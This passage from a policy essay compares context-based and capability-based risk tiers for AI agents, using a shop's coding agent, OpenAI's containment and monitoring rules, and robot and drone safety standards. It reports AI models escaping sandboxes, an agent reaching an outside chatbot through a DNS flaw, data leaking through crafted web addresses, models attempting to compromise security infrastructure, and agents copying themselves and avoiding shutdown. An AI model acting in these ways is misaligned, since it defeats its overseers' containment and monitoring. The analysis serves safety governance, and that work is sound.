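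Liu and colleagues' examples also show how much depends on the assessor. An agent with full authority to execute transactions should get 3 for action authority. Yet they give 1 to their typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments. It ends up in Tier 2, below the tool that only advises. They name subjective scoring as a main limitation.

For coding assistants, the paper describes four deployment models with an expected tier for each. Autocomplete should be in Tier 1, an agent that edits files with approval in Tier 2, one that works alone for half an hour or more in Tier 2 or 3, and one connected to production systems in Tier 3. But the paper's scoring puts an autocomplete tool in Tier 2, because it keeps the session in memory and may see confidential code. Under this rule, few useful tools in a real company would qualify for Tier 1.

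### The coding agent under three schemes

We can score the agent that repairs a shop's payment software in each of its four settings. For the scores below, we assume the shop's code is confidential, the agent remembers each session, and a person can interrupt it in every setting.

| Dimension | Sealed sandbox | Sandbox with permitted sites | Live systems | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
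| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling (whether errors build on each other) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Blast radius (how widely a failure spreads) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Persistence of memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
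| Aggregation of data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17** | **21** | **25** | **26** |
| **Tier** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

In the sandbox with permitted sites, the only score of 3 is for system reach, because third parties own the sites that supply software packages. Another assessor might decide that downloading a package doesn't count as reaching a third party's system and score it 2. The agent would then drop to Tier 2, and the company might avoid outside validation and a board decision. If the 3 stands, limiting the agent to a short list of sites doesn't lower its rating compared with open internet access.

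The other two schemes divide the same settings differently:

| Setting | Governance tier | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| **Sealed sandbox** | Singular | Can run unattended, since nothing can leave |
| **Sandbox with permitted sites** | Singular, until it downloads something that another organisation's agent wrote | Needs supervision, unless the company blocks every way to send data out |
| **Live systems** | Singular, until customers' agents write some of the bug reports | Needs supervision, unless the company filters out text from customers |
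| **Open internet** | Open | Needs supervision, unless the agent has no confidential code or data |

Blocking uploads may not be enough in the sandbox that allows only permitted sites, because an agent can hide data in the address of a page it requests. For a travel assistant, Meta therefore suggests not letting the agent visit web addresses it has constructed itself.

The schemes differ most on the live systems. Meta would let the agent work on them unattended once the company has filtered its input, while Liu and colleagues would still put it in Tier 3. The filter stops outsiders from hijacking the agent but doesn't stop bad commands the agent produces on its own. A company worried about both risks would have to filter the input and apply the Tier 3 controls.

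### The EU's list of purposes

The European Union's AI Act also bases requirements on context, but mainly on a system's purpose. One group of high-risk systems covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also lists critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and notes that only particular uses within each field are covered. The other group is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

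Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for both groups. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin.

A system that ranks job applicants could be high-risk because of its purpose, even if the employer runs it on a locked server with no network connection. An unfair ranking harms applicants through the employer's decision, and isolating the server does nothing to prevent that. By contrast, the coding agent's task of repairing a shop's payment software probably isn't on the list in any of the four settings, even when the agent has credentials for the customer database.

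A list of purposes works well for harm from decisions about people, but poorly for harm that an agent does directly to computer systems. IMDA covers some of both kinds of harm because its factors include the use case as well as the agent's access. Purpose is also harder to define for a general-purpose agent, which might rank applicants and repair code on the same day.

### Cost, knowledge and incentives

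The simplest argument for context tiers is that they put effort where the risk is. In the earlier invented figures, destructive commands caused an expected loss of a hundredth of a cent per task in the sealed sandbox and $100 per task on the live payment system. If a human review cost $5 per task and caught every such command, it would save an expected $95 per task on the live system, after its own cost, but lose almost $5 per task in the sandbox.

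Dayos shows that a company can run such a system. A biweekly audit covers a sample of the requests that its agent handles alone. Dayos retired its old ticketing software within 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. But the saving came from replacing the software, and IMDA gives no error rates, so the case is better evidence that tiers are practical than that they are safe.

A second argument is that the deployer knows the setting. The shop's staff know which database holds customer records and whether last night's backup worked, and the model's developer doesn't. Limits on access also make an agent easier to assess. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Companies usually respond by narrowing what the agent can do until a conventional risk assessment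 can cover it, which makes the agent less useful for open-ended work.

Context tiers can also reward companies for building safer settings. Under the Rule of Two, a shop that stops customers' text from reaching its coding agent can let the agent work without constant approvals, so the safer design also saves staff time. The scoring scheme gives a much weaker incentive. On the live systems, the agent scores 3 each for action authority, blast radius and data sensitivity, and it stays in Tier 3 unless the shop lowers all three scores, even though lowering one or two would make it safer.

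### A weak model and a strong one

The main objection is that a weak model and a very strong one get the same context tier if they run in the same environment. Suppose the shop replaces the model in its sealed sandbox with one that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. The network is still off and the agent still has no credentials, so its score stays at 17 and its tier at 2. Liu and colleagues do ask users to reassess an agent when its capabilities change, but none of the twelve dimensions measures how strong the model is. Their separate checklist of 20 coding capabilities helps users choose their answers but doesn't count towards the score.

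For most everyday harm, defenders of tiering by environment have a good reply, which is that an agent's access limits the damage it can do. That limit is the same for every model that stays within its access. A weak model that deletes a database does as much damage as a strong one, and may well make that mistake more often. The limit also doesn't depend on capability tests, which can miss an ability, because an agent can't misuse a password it has no way to obtain.

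The reply fails if the model can get the password anyway. The sealed sandbox's score of 1 for system reach is based on what the shop intends the agent to reach. Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, so it would be unwise to assume that every model will stay within such limits.

It also fails if the model's answer is itself dangerous. An assistant that only answers staff questions gets the lowest score for action authority, whether its model can barely summarise a memo or could give expert help with a pathogen. The Liu and colleagues rubric does include the sensitivity of the assistant's data, but dangerous knowledge may be in the model itself and not in any database the company has connected.

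A context tier also can't do much about a hostile deployer. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 targets, with the agent doing 80–90% of the work. The attackers chose the agent's setting and had no reason to restrict it.

Reid and colleagues themselves consider a model's capability when the environment offers too little control. An agent in an open environment, they say, might copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. Caps on spending and on the number of copies could limit the damage, but one of the few preventive measures they suggest is using a model below a certain capability threshold. They see setting that threshold as more a job for the leading AI developers and safety researchers than for the company deploying the agent.

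## The case for using capability and environment together

A sandbox gives more protection against a weak model than against one that can break out of it. People who want tiers to depend on both capability and environment start from this fact. They argue that a model needs containment strong enough for its capabilities, along with other safeguards that depend on where it works.

A stronger model in the shop's coding agent would therefore need a stronger sandbox, even if the task stayed the same and the agent still had no credentials. Isolation helps much less on the live payment system, because the agent needs access to do its job. The shop has to rely on backups, release approval and monitoring there.

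### Abilities, opportunities and tendencies

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* supplies much of the theory. It proposes that auditing should be proportional to both a system's capabilities and its available affordances. The paper traces an AI system's effects on the world back to its behaviour, which is what it actually does in a particular context. Behaviour depends on the system's available affordances and on its absolute capabilities and propensities, meaning everything it could do and its tendency to do it.

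The coding agent might be able to write an attack on a payment server, but only the live network contains a server to attack. Neither a capability test nor a list of the agent's permissions is enough on its own to predict what the agent will do.

Apollo Research recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. If the shop wanted to give its agent a key to the release system, an auditor would ask what this model could do with the key. The shop would need to ask again after upgrading the model, because the answer might differ.

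Some affordances also let a system gain others. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives the example that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. It also warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. A capable model may therefore eventually reach more than its initial permissions suggest.

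*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The profile accounts for the environment through efficacy, which is an agent's ability to affect its surroundings. The shop's coding agent is equally general in all four settings, but its efficacy is much greater on the live systems than in the sealed sandbox. A profile shows this difference more clearly than a single score would, but a regulator would still have to decide which safeguards each profile needs.

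A scheme can appear to combine capability and environment while measuring only the environment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, considers an agent's design, access controls and capabilities, so that riskier systems get more scrutiny and low-risk ones get less. But its "capabilities" are actions such as running code or altering an agent's permissions. Two coding agents that are both allowed to run code share that capability, even if one model is far better at attacking a sandbox. A combined scheme needs to measure the model's skill separately.

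### Tiers set by expected harm

A risk manager needs a common unit to combine measurements of capability and environment into one tier, and Caputo and colleagues propose expected harm. The manager traces how the model's characteristics could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. This involves estimating things outside the model, such as how likely attackers are to steal its weights or get past its safeguards, and what they would do next. Governments may be better placed than AI companies to make some of these estimates, for example by surveying malicious groups.

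A risk-tier scheme can require containment or give credit for it. For example, a regulator might require a sandbox for every model in a high tier, or a company might use a sandbox as evidence that the expected harm is low enough for a lower tier.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of matching safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a company estimates how much each safeguard reduces risk and what it costs, then chooses a combination that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. The result is checked through reporting or outside audits. Alternatively, a regulator sets the safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. This is less flexible, but may work better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

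Expected harm is easiest to estimate where there are records of past harm, as there are in cybersecurity. The memo predicts that minor AI attacks on weak systems will come before major ones on well-defended systems, which would give risk managers some warning. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to quantify. Where harm can't be quantified, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios, and where scenarios aren't possible either, tiers based on capability.

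### How a stronger model shrinks the containment credit

Some invented figures show how capability and environment interact. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a year inside a sandbox. In one task in 10,000, an agent attempts something harmful outside the sandbox, and the boundary fails once in 1,000 attempts. The expected number of escapes is:

tasks × attempts per task × failures per attempt = 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 a year

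Without a boundary, all 1,000 attempts would get out. The company then switches to a stronger model that gets through once in ten attempts, and changes nothing else.

| | Harmful attempts a year | Attempts that get through | Escapes a year | Containment credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No boundary** | 1,000 | All | 1,000 | None |
| **Boundary, weaker model** | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Factor of 1,000 |
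| **Boundary, stronger model** | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | Factor of 10 |

The sandbox is still useful, since it cuts escapes from 1,000 a year to 100. But if the company had dropped other safeguards because the sandbox used to cut escapes by a factor of 1,000, it would now need to bring many of them back. It could return to one escape a year by building a boundary that stops the stronger model 999 times in 1,000, cutting the work to 100,000 tasks a year, or finding a model that makes a harmful attempt only once in a million tasks.

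A stronger model may make fewer harmful attempts. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in a cyber evaluation to see whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests. Astra, a more capable model, never tried. Its better behaviour might offset some or all of the risk from its greater ability to break out.

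If agents make no break-out attempt in n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of attempts is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without an attempt, on tasks that resemble the agents' real work. By the same rule, about 3,000 failed break-out attempts would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for the boundary, provided that the attacks are as good as the ones the model would make. Automated testing could realistically run that many.

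The calculation also leaves out two things that could make a stronger model more dangerous. It treats each attempt as independent, but once an agent finds a flaw, other copies of the model may be able to use it until someone fixes it. A boundary could hold for months and then fail many times in one day. The calculation also counts escapes but not the damage from each, and a stronger model can probably do more damage.

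### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

OpenAI has published the fullest example of a scheme that combines capability and environment in practice. The company explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it adapts its monitoring, alignment and security measures to each model's "capabilities, operating environment, and level of risk".

OpenAI applies its strictest isolation to research workloads that involve Astra or cyber models, and to all other cyber-related workloads, so either the model or the task can trigger it. It requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code and designs its network controls so that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them.

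The monitoring rules use different triggers. In August, for models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI required monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

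OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. The increase varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million a year running its models would pay another $2 million to monitor all of that use, so it has a reason not to monitor weak models in settings where they can do little harm.

In November, OpenAI described how its safeguards change from research to use by staff and then to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has delayed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, and GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them. A Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out which protections OpenAI mainly relies on at each stage:

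| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| **Research** | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| **Internal deployment** | The internet, staff messages on Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| **External deployment** | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

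OpenAI contains its research models most tightly because it trusts them least. They haven't completed the safety training and reviews needed for release, and the company doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Research can also involve unusually large systems, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Training produces huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

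OpenAI therefore puts three barriers around research models. A sandbox limits their permissions, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers. If a model does reach the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the job. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, all output from frontier research models stops.

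In September, a research agent exploited a faulty setting in the DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

OpenAI can't isolate a model as strictly once staff use it for real work, so it first asks for more evidence about the model's behaviour. It tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how the model acts. It also adds the public version's classifiers for cyber and biological misuse. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, a check that sends risky actions back to the user. Monitors look especially for attempts to move data out of the company.

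After release, OpenAI also has to deal with users who try to cause harm. It has outside testers examine its most capable models before release, and afterwards it investigates suspicious activity across accounts. It gives some of the strongest cyber and biological capabilities only to vetted defenders and researchers.

Controlled research models can thus run before they have passed every test for release, but they need stricter isolation than a released model. OpenAI narrowed this allowance in August, when it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" for this documentation.

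OpenAI's accounts show that a leading developer can operate rules like these, though the company describes great cost and delay to its research. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how much the rules reduce risk, because they mostly describe controls that the company designed and runs itself.

### A matrix for the coding agent

A shop has no research cluster, but it can apply the same reasoning to its coding agent. The illustrative matrix below covers only the risk of damage to computer systems. The ordinary model can't escape a well-maintained sandbox. A stronger one can exploit known flaws the shop hasn't fixed, and the strongest can find new flaws in well-defended software, as Astra can.

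| Setting | Ordinary model | Exploits known flaws | Finds new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sealed sandbox** | Standard virtual machine; can run unattended | Also prompt security updates and a test of the barriers | Several separate barriers; live monitoring that can stop the agent |
| **Sandbox with permitted sites** | Block uploads | Also fetch packages only through a server that the shop controls | No connection; staff bring in the packages |
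| **Live systems** | Narrow credentials, backups, and a person to approve releases | Also live monitoring | Also evidence that the model stays within its permissions |
| **Open internet** | Spending cap; no confidential data | Also live monitoring | Only through a service whose developer screens for misuse and can stop the agent |

Capability changes the containment rules most in the sealed sandbox, where safety depends almost entirely on the barrier. On the live systems, even the ordinary model needs narrow credentials and backups, and a stronger model needs these and some extra protections.

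For the strongest model, the matrix rules out a sandbox that can connect to permitted sites. The model in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages, so a package server controlled by the shop might not be enough. Staff could copy the packages into a sealed sandbox by hand. This would be slower, but the agent would have no connection to attack.

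The earlier scoring scheme left the sealed sandbox in Tier 2 when the shop switched to a much stronger model. In the matrix, the same switch adds a requirement for extra barriers and live monitoring. A tier based on capability alone would also require these for the strongest model, but it would require them on the live systems too, where extra barriers would either block the agent's work or do little good.

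### Complexity, gaming and measurement error

Even this small matrix has twelve sets of rules. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, so a full version with the same levels and settings might have 36. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) from the policy research institute criticises both approaches that the matrix combines. Rules based on use can burden developers as much as rules based on models, partly because compliance costs discourage customers. Rules based on models are poorly aimed, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. A combined scheme could have both problems.

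Dividing the work would ease the burden, because the developer could rate the model and the shop would only have to look up the rules for its own setting. Companies that already write safety cases would have less extra work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case already covers deployment "in a given context". But a shop that connects several models through its own software may build an agent that is stronger than any developer's rating suggests, and someone would still have to test the whole agent.

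A matrix also gives companies two ways to cheat, by underrating the model or by exaggerating how well they control its environment. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be greatest for the most capable systems, and think that auditors and government mandates would reduce the problem but not remove it. Giving strong models a smaller credit reduces what a company gains by claiming that such a model is contained, but makes underrating the model more valuable. In the invented example, passing off the stronger model as the weaker one would raise the claimed credit from a factor of 10 to 1,000.

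The most serious difficulty is measurement. Suppose the true rate of harmful attempts and the boundary's true failure rate could each be ten times higher or lower than the company's estimates. The company's estimate is one escape a year, but the true number could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 100. A scheme that uses only capability would leave out this range, but the uncertainty would remain in an unstated assumption about where people will use the model.

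Caputo and colleagues suggest safety buffers, which put borderline systems in the higher tier. The buffers should be wider where measurements are poorer and where the potential harm is greater. A company should therefore get credit only for the containment its tests support. If nobody has tested a boundary against a model of similar strength, the cautious choice is to give no credit, so the model needs the same other safeguards inside the sandbox as outside it.

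## How robot and drone safety rules use controlled space

A factory robot can swing a car door at full speed if nobody can get near it. If people work beside it, the robot has to move slowly, press lightly or stop when someone comes close. The rules for industrial robots, driverless trucks and drones all place fewer limits on a machine when the space around it is better controlled. These reduced limits are containment credits, and all three fields have formulas for them and a long record of accidents.

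### Fenced robots and shared floors

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to companies that make robots. Part 2 applies to integrators, who build a robot into a production line along with its tools and safeguards. New editions of both parts came out in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions.

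Traditionally, a fence or a light curtain surrounds the robot. A light curtain is a set of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that crossing the curtain stops the robot before the person can reach it. The robot can run at full speed as long as nobody crosses.

An integrator who wants people inside the robot's space has to limit the robot instead. The 2025 edition sets out three methods:

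- **Hand-guided control:** a person steers the robot by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure.

A force limit also restricts speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the energy a collision transfers has to stay below a threshold for the body part the robot might hit. A heavier robot carries more energy at the same speed, so it generally has to move more slowly.

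With separation monitoring, the robot can speed up again when people leave. In the cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if someone enters the protective field and runs at normal speed if the warning field is clear. When someone is in the warning field, the robot's speed rises steadily with their distance, reaching half speed when they are halfway across.

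Sharing the floor with people slows a robot's production somewhat. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on a robot whose stop zone grows as the robot speeds up and shrinks as it slows down. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety stops. A fixed zone around everything the robot could reach would have stopped it more often.

### Why the standard assesses the application

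The 2025 edition of Part 2 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition with identical text, explains that an integrator can design and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot alone. The application includes the robot, the objects it handles, its program and the machinery around it.

BSI compares a robot handling a small, hot metal bolt, which can burn someone, with one handling a bulky but harmless box of paper tissues. A manufacturer can build an arm that never presses hard, but can't know which of these it will carry. AI developers have the same problem when customers choose a model's tools and permissions.

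The robot's own abilities still count. Part 1 now puts a robot in Class I if its moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, its force is at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and its speed is at most 250 mm per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and its safety functions, such as speed monitoring, must meet a higher reliability standard. The 2011 edition set that higher standard for all robots. Hartmann and colleagues expect the change to make safety cheaper for small robots.

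ISO 10218 considers both the robot's capability and its environment, and divides the work between two companies. The manufacturer classifies the robot and documents its safety functions. The integrator assesses what could go wrong where the robot will work. This assessment covers 22 kinds of task, up from 10 in the 2011 edition. The longer list includes disposal, software integration and later changes to the application.

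Many of the limits are now software settings, which someone could change without moving a fence. The 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorised changes, checksums that reveal altered settings, and an assessment of cyber threats.

The standard also assumes a good deal of control. It covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover robots that serve the public, however light or slow they are.

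### A separation distance, worked out

The rules for calculating a safe distance are in an annex to Part 2. They came from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* gives a simplified version, which assumes that the person and the robot are moving straight towards each other:

distance = (v_h + v_r) × t_react + (v_h + v_r/2) × t_stop + margins

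Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. During the reaction time, t_react, the system has not yet responded, so both keep moving at full speed. During the stopping time, t_stop, the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. A robot that brakes steadily covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in that time.

The example below assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this as the walking speed set by ISO 13855, a standard for placing safeguards. The margins come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which used them for a small robot arm: 8 cm for a hand that reaches in before the sensors detect it, and 4 cm for errors in measuring where the person and robot are. The robot's speeds and times are invented.

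| | Fast robot | Slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot speed** | 1 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| **Reaction time** | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| **Stopping time** | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| **Gap closed during reaction** | 0.26 m | 0.19 m |
| **Gap closed during braking** | 0.84 m | 0.17 m |
| **Margins** | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.22 m** | **0.48 m** |

The fast robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.22 m away, but the slow one can keep moving until the person is within half a metre, so people can work much closer to it without interrupting it.

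Most of the distance in the fast case comes from the person, who walks 0.8 m before the robot stops. Halving only the stopping time would therefore cut the distance by 0.42 m, while halving only the robot's speed would cut it by 0.15 m. Delay also matters for AI agents. OpenAI took hours to stop the research agent that had got past its network controls.

A light curtain gives less assurance around a more capable machine. If the machine can walk, for example, the safety distance is harder to calculate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* examines a humanoid robot behind a light curtain. The robot may be walking towards the curtain when a person crosses it, and its stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The study restricts the robot's route and speed and uses the longest measured stopping time to calculate a distance, but it does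 not present that distance as certified.

### Driverless trucks and their zones

Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover robots on unmanned trucks and other mobile platforms. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which divides the floor into zones with different requirements.

| Zone | Who may be there | What the truck has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating zone** | People on foot, with room to step aside | Detect people in its path and stop in time |
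| **Operating hazard zone** | People on foot, but with too little clearance or incomplete detection | Slow down and give a warning |
| **Restricted zone** | Authorised staff only | Follow limits that take account of who may enter |
| **Confined zone** | Nobody while the trucks are running; guards and interlocked gates keep people out | Can work without detecting people |

A truck may pass through several of these zones on one trip, so its safety tier changes as it moves. An error about which zone it is in could leave it driving too fast among people. A similar arrangement for AI agents would adjust safeguards whenever an agent gained or lost a permission, instead of setting them once at launch.

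### From a drone's size to an assurance level

Drone regulators have turned the same trade-off into a scoring system. JARUS, an international group of experts from aviation authorities, publishes a method for flights that are too risky for the simplest drone rules but don't need full aircraft certification. The method aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who aren't involved in the flight. Version 2.5, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), has ten steps. Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, sets out its own version in *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

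The operator first describes the flight (step 1), then looks up a ground risk class (step 2). The class depends on the drone's size and top speed, and on the most crowded place beneath the flight area and a safety buffer around it. These are the classes for smaller drones:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled ground** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
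| **Fewer than 5** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Fewer than 50** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Fewer than 500** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Fewer than 5,000** | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Fewer than 50,000** | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **More than 50,000** | 7 | 8 | Outside the method |

Only people involved in the flight are present on controlled ground. A drone's class usually depends on both the drone and where it flies, but a drone of 250 grams or less that flies no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 1 even over a crowd, because it can do so little harm.

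The operator can then claim credit for other protections (step 3). If people are mostly indoors and the drone can't break through a roof, the class falls by one or two. A parachute or another way of softening the impact can also lower it by one or two. Each class usually represents about a tenfold difference in risk. If the final class is still above 7, the operation needs certification or another approach.

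The risk of colliding with crewed aircraft is rated on a separate scale, from a (almost no other traffic) to d. The operator finds the starting class for the airspace (step 4) and can lower it, for instance by flying at quieter times (step 5). The final class determines how well the drone or its pilot must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft (step 6).

The ground and air classes together determine an assurance level from I to VI (step 7), which is how confident the regulator needs to be that the flight will stay under control. The operator then works out how strongly to contain the drone (step 8), finds the required standard for each of 17 safety objectives (step 9), and assembles the evidence (step 10).

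### One drone over a range and over a town

Suppose a drone with a 2.5 m wingspan and a top speed of 30 metres per second flies in two places, and the airspace is in class b in both.

| | Controlled area | Town with 3,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting ground risk class** | 1 | 6 |
| **Credit because people are indoors** | None | −1 |
| **Final ground risk class** | 1 | 5 |
| **Assurance level** | II | IV |
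| **Objectives with nothing to show the regulator** | 6 | 0 |
| **Objectives at the low standard** | 10 | 1 |
| **Objectives at the medium standard** | 1 | 12 |
| **Objectives at the high standard** | 0 | 4 |

At the low standard, the operator generally only declares that it has met an objective. At the medium standard, it provides evidence such as test results. At the high standard, a competent third party checks that the objective has been met. The operator normally doesn't have to prove anything about the drone's manufacturer to fly over the controlled area, but it needs supporting evidence to fly over the town. A parachute with good test results would lower the town flight to level III.

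Controlling the ground does not reduce the risk in the air, though. If the airspace were in class c, the flight over the controlled area would need level IV, just like the flight over the town. A containment credit should likewise apply only to the harm that the barrier prevents.

The containment step can also require stronger containment when the assurance level is low, because a drone with little evidence of reliability is a bigger problem if it escapes. For example, if the surrounding area averages 20,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor gathering within a kilometre exceeds 40,000 people, the drone needs medium containment at level II but only low containment at level IV. The controlled area therefore reduces the evidence the operator needs about the drone itself, but increases the evidence needed that the drone will stay inside.

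JARUS also makes each credit depend on proof. A protection's rating is the lower of how well it works and how well the operator has shown that it works. An excellent parachute supported only by a declaration therefore gets a low rating, which earns no credit under the standard table.

The largest reduction has weaker checks. Moving the flight from the town to controlled ground lowers the starting class by five, nominally a factor of about 100,000 if each class represents a factor of ten. But the operator is responsible for keeping other people out, and the regulator "may request evidence" of how it will do so. JARUS warns regulators to watch for another form of gaming, in which an operator adds land it never intends to use to its flight area and so changes which places count as surroundings.

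### What happens when people cross the boundary

Accident records show how these boundaries fail for robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. In 32, a robot moving under its own power hit or otherwise contacted the person. Maintenance was under way in 24. Where the records named the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

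In a case federal investigators examined in 1984, a robot's arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without switching off the power or locking it out (securing the switch so nobody can turn it back on). In a later case, someone was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started moving again. Layne concludes that the best prevention is to respect the guarded area and to shut down and lock out the power during non-routine work.

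These workers had a reason to be close to the machine. A fence separates people from a robot during normal production, but someone needs to go inside to clear a jam. A safety case for a robot cell that covers only normal production would leave out most of the situations in which people died.

We can't tell from the data how often fences fail. Only about a quarter of Layne's records mention a cell, cage or curtain, and the others may omit one that was present. We also don't know how many hours people spent near fenced and unfenced robots.

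Newer figures cover less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. The robot was caged in 150, uncaged in 336 and impossible to classify in 590. Uncaged robots were involved in 69% of the claims where the setting was known. This fits the idea that fences protect people but doesn't establish it, because uncaged robots may have had more people around them.

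Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology may have contributed. Without a count of robots or working hours, it is hard to say how much.

A boundary also has to detect the part of the body at risk. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, and the paper calls for guards that can detect individual extremities. ISO 13855 partly addresses this problem by requiring coarser sensors to be placed further from the robot. Under its formula, a light curtain that can detect only objects at least 30 mm wide has to be 128 mm further away than one that can detect 14 mm objects.

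Some injuries are unrelated to the boundary, and an automatic stop would not have prevented them. In Ohio, about a fifth of claims came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and the robot had no power in 202 cases.
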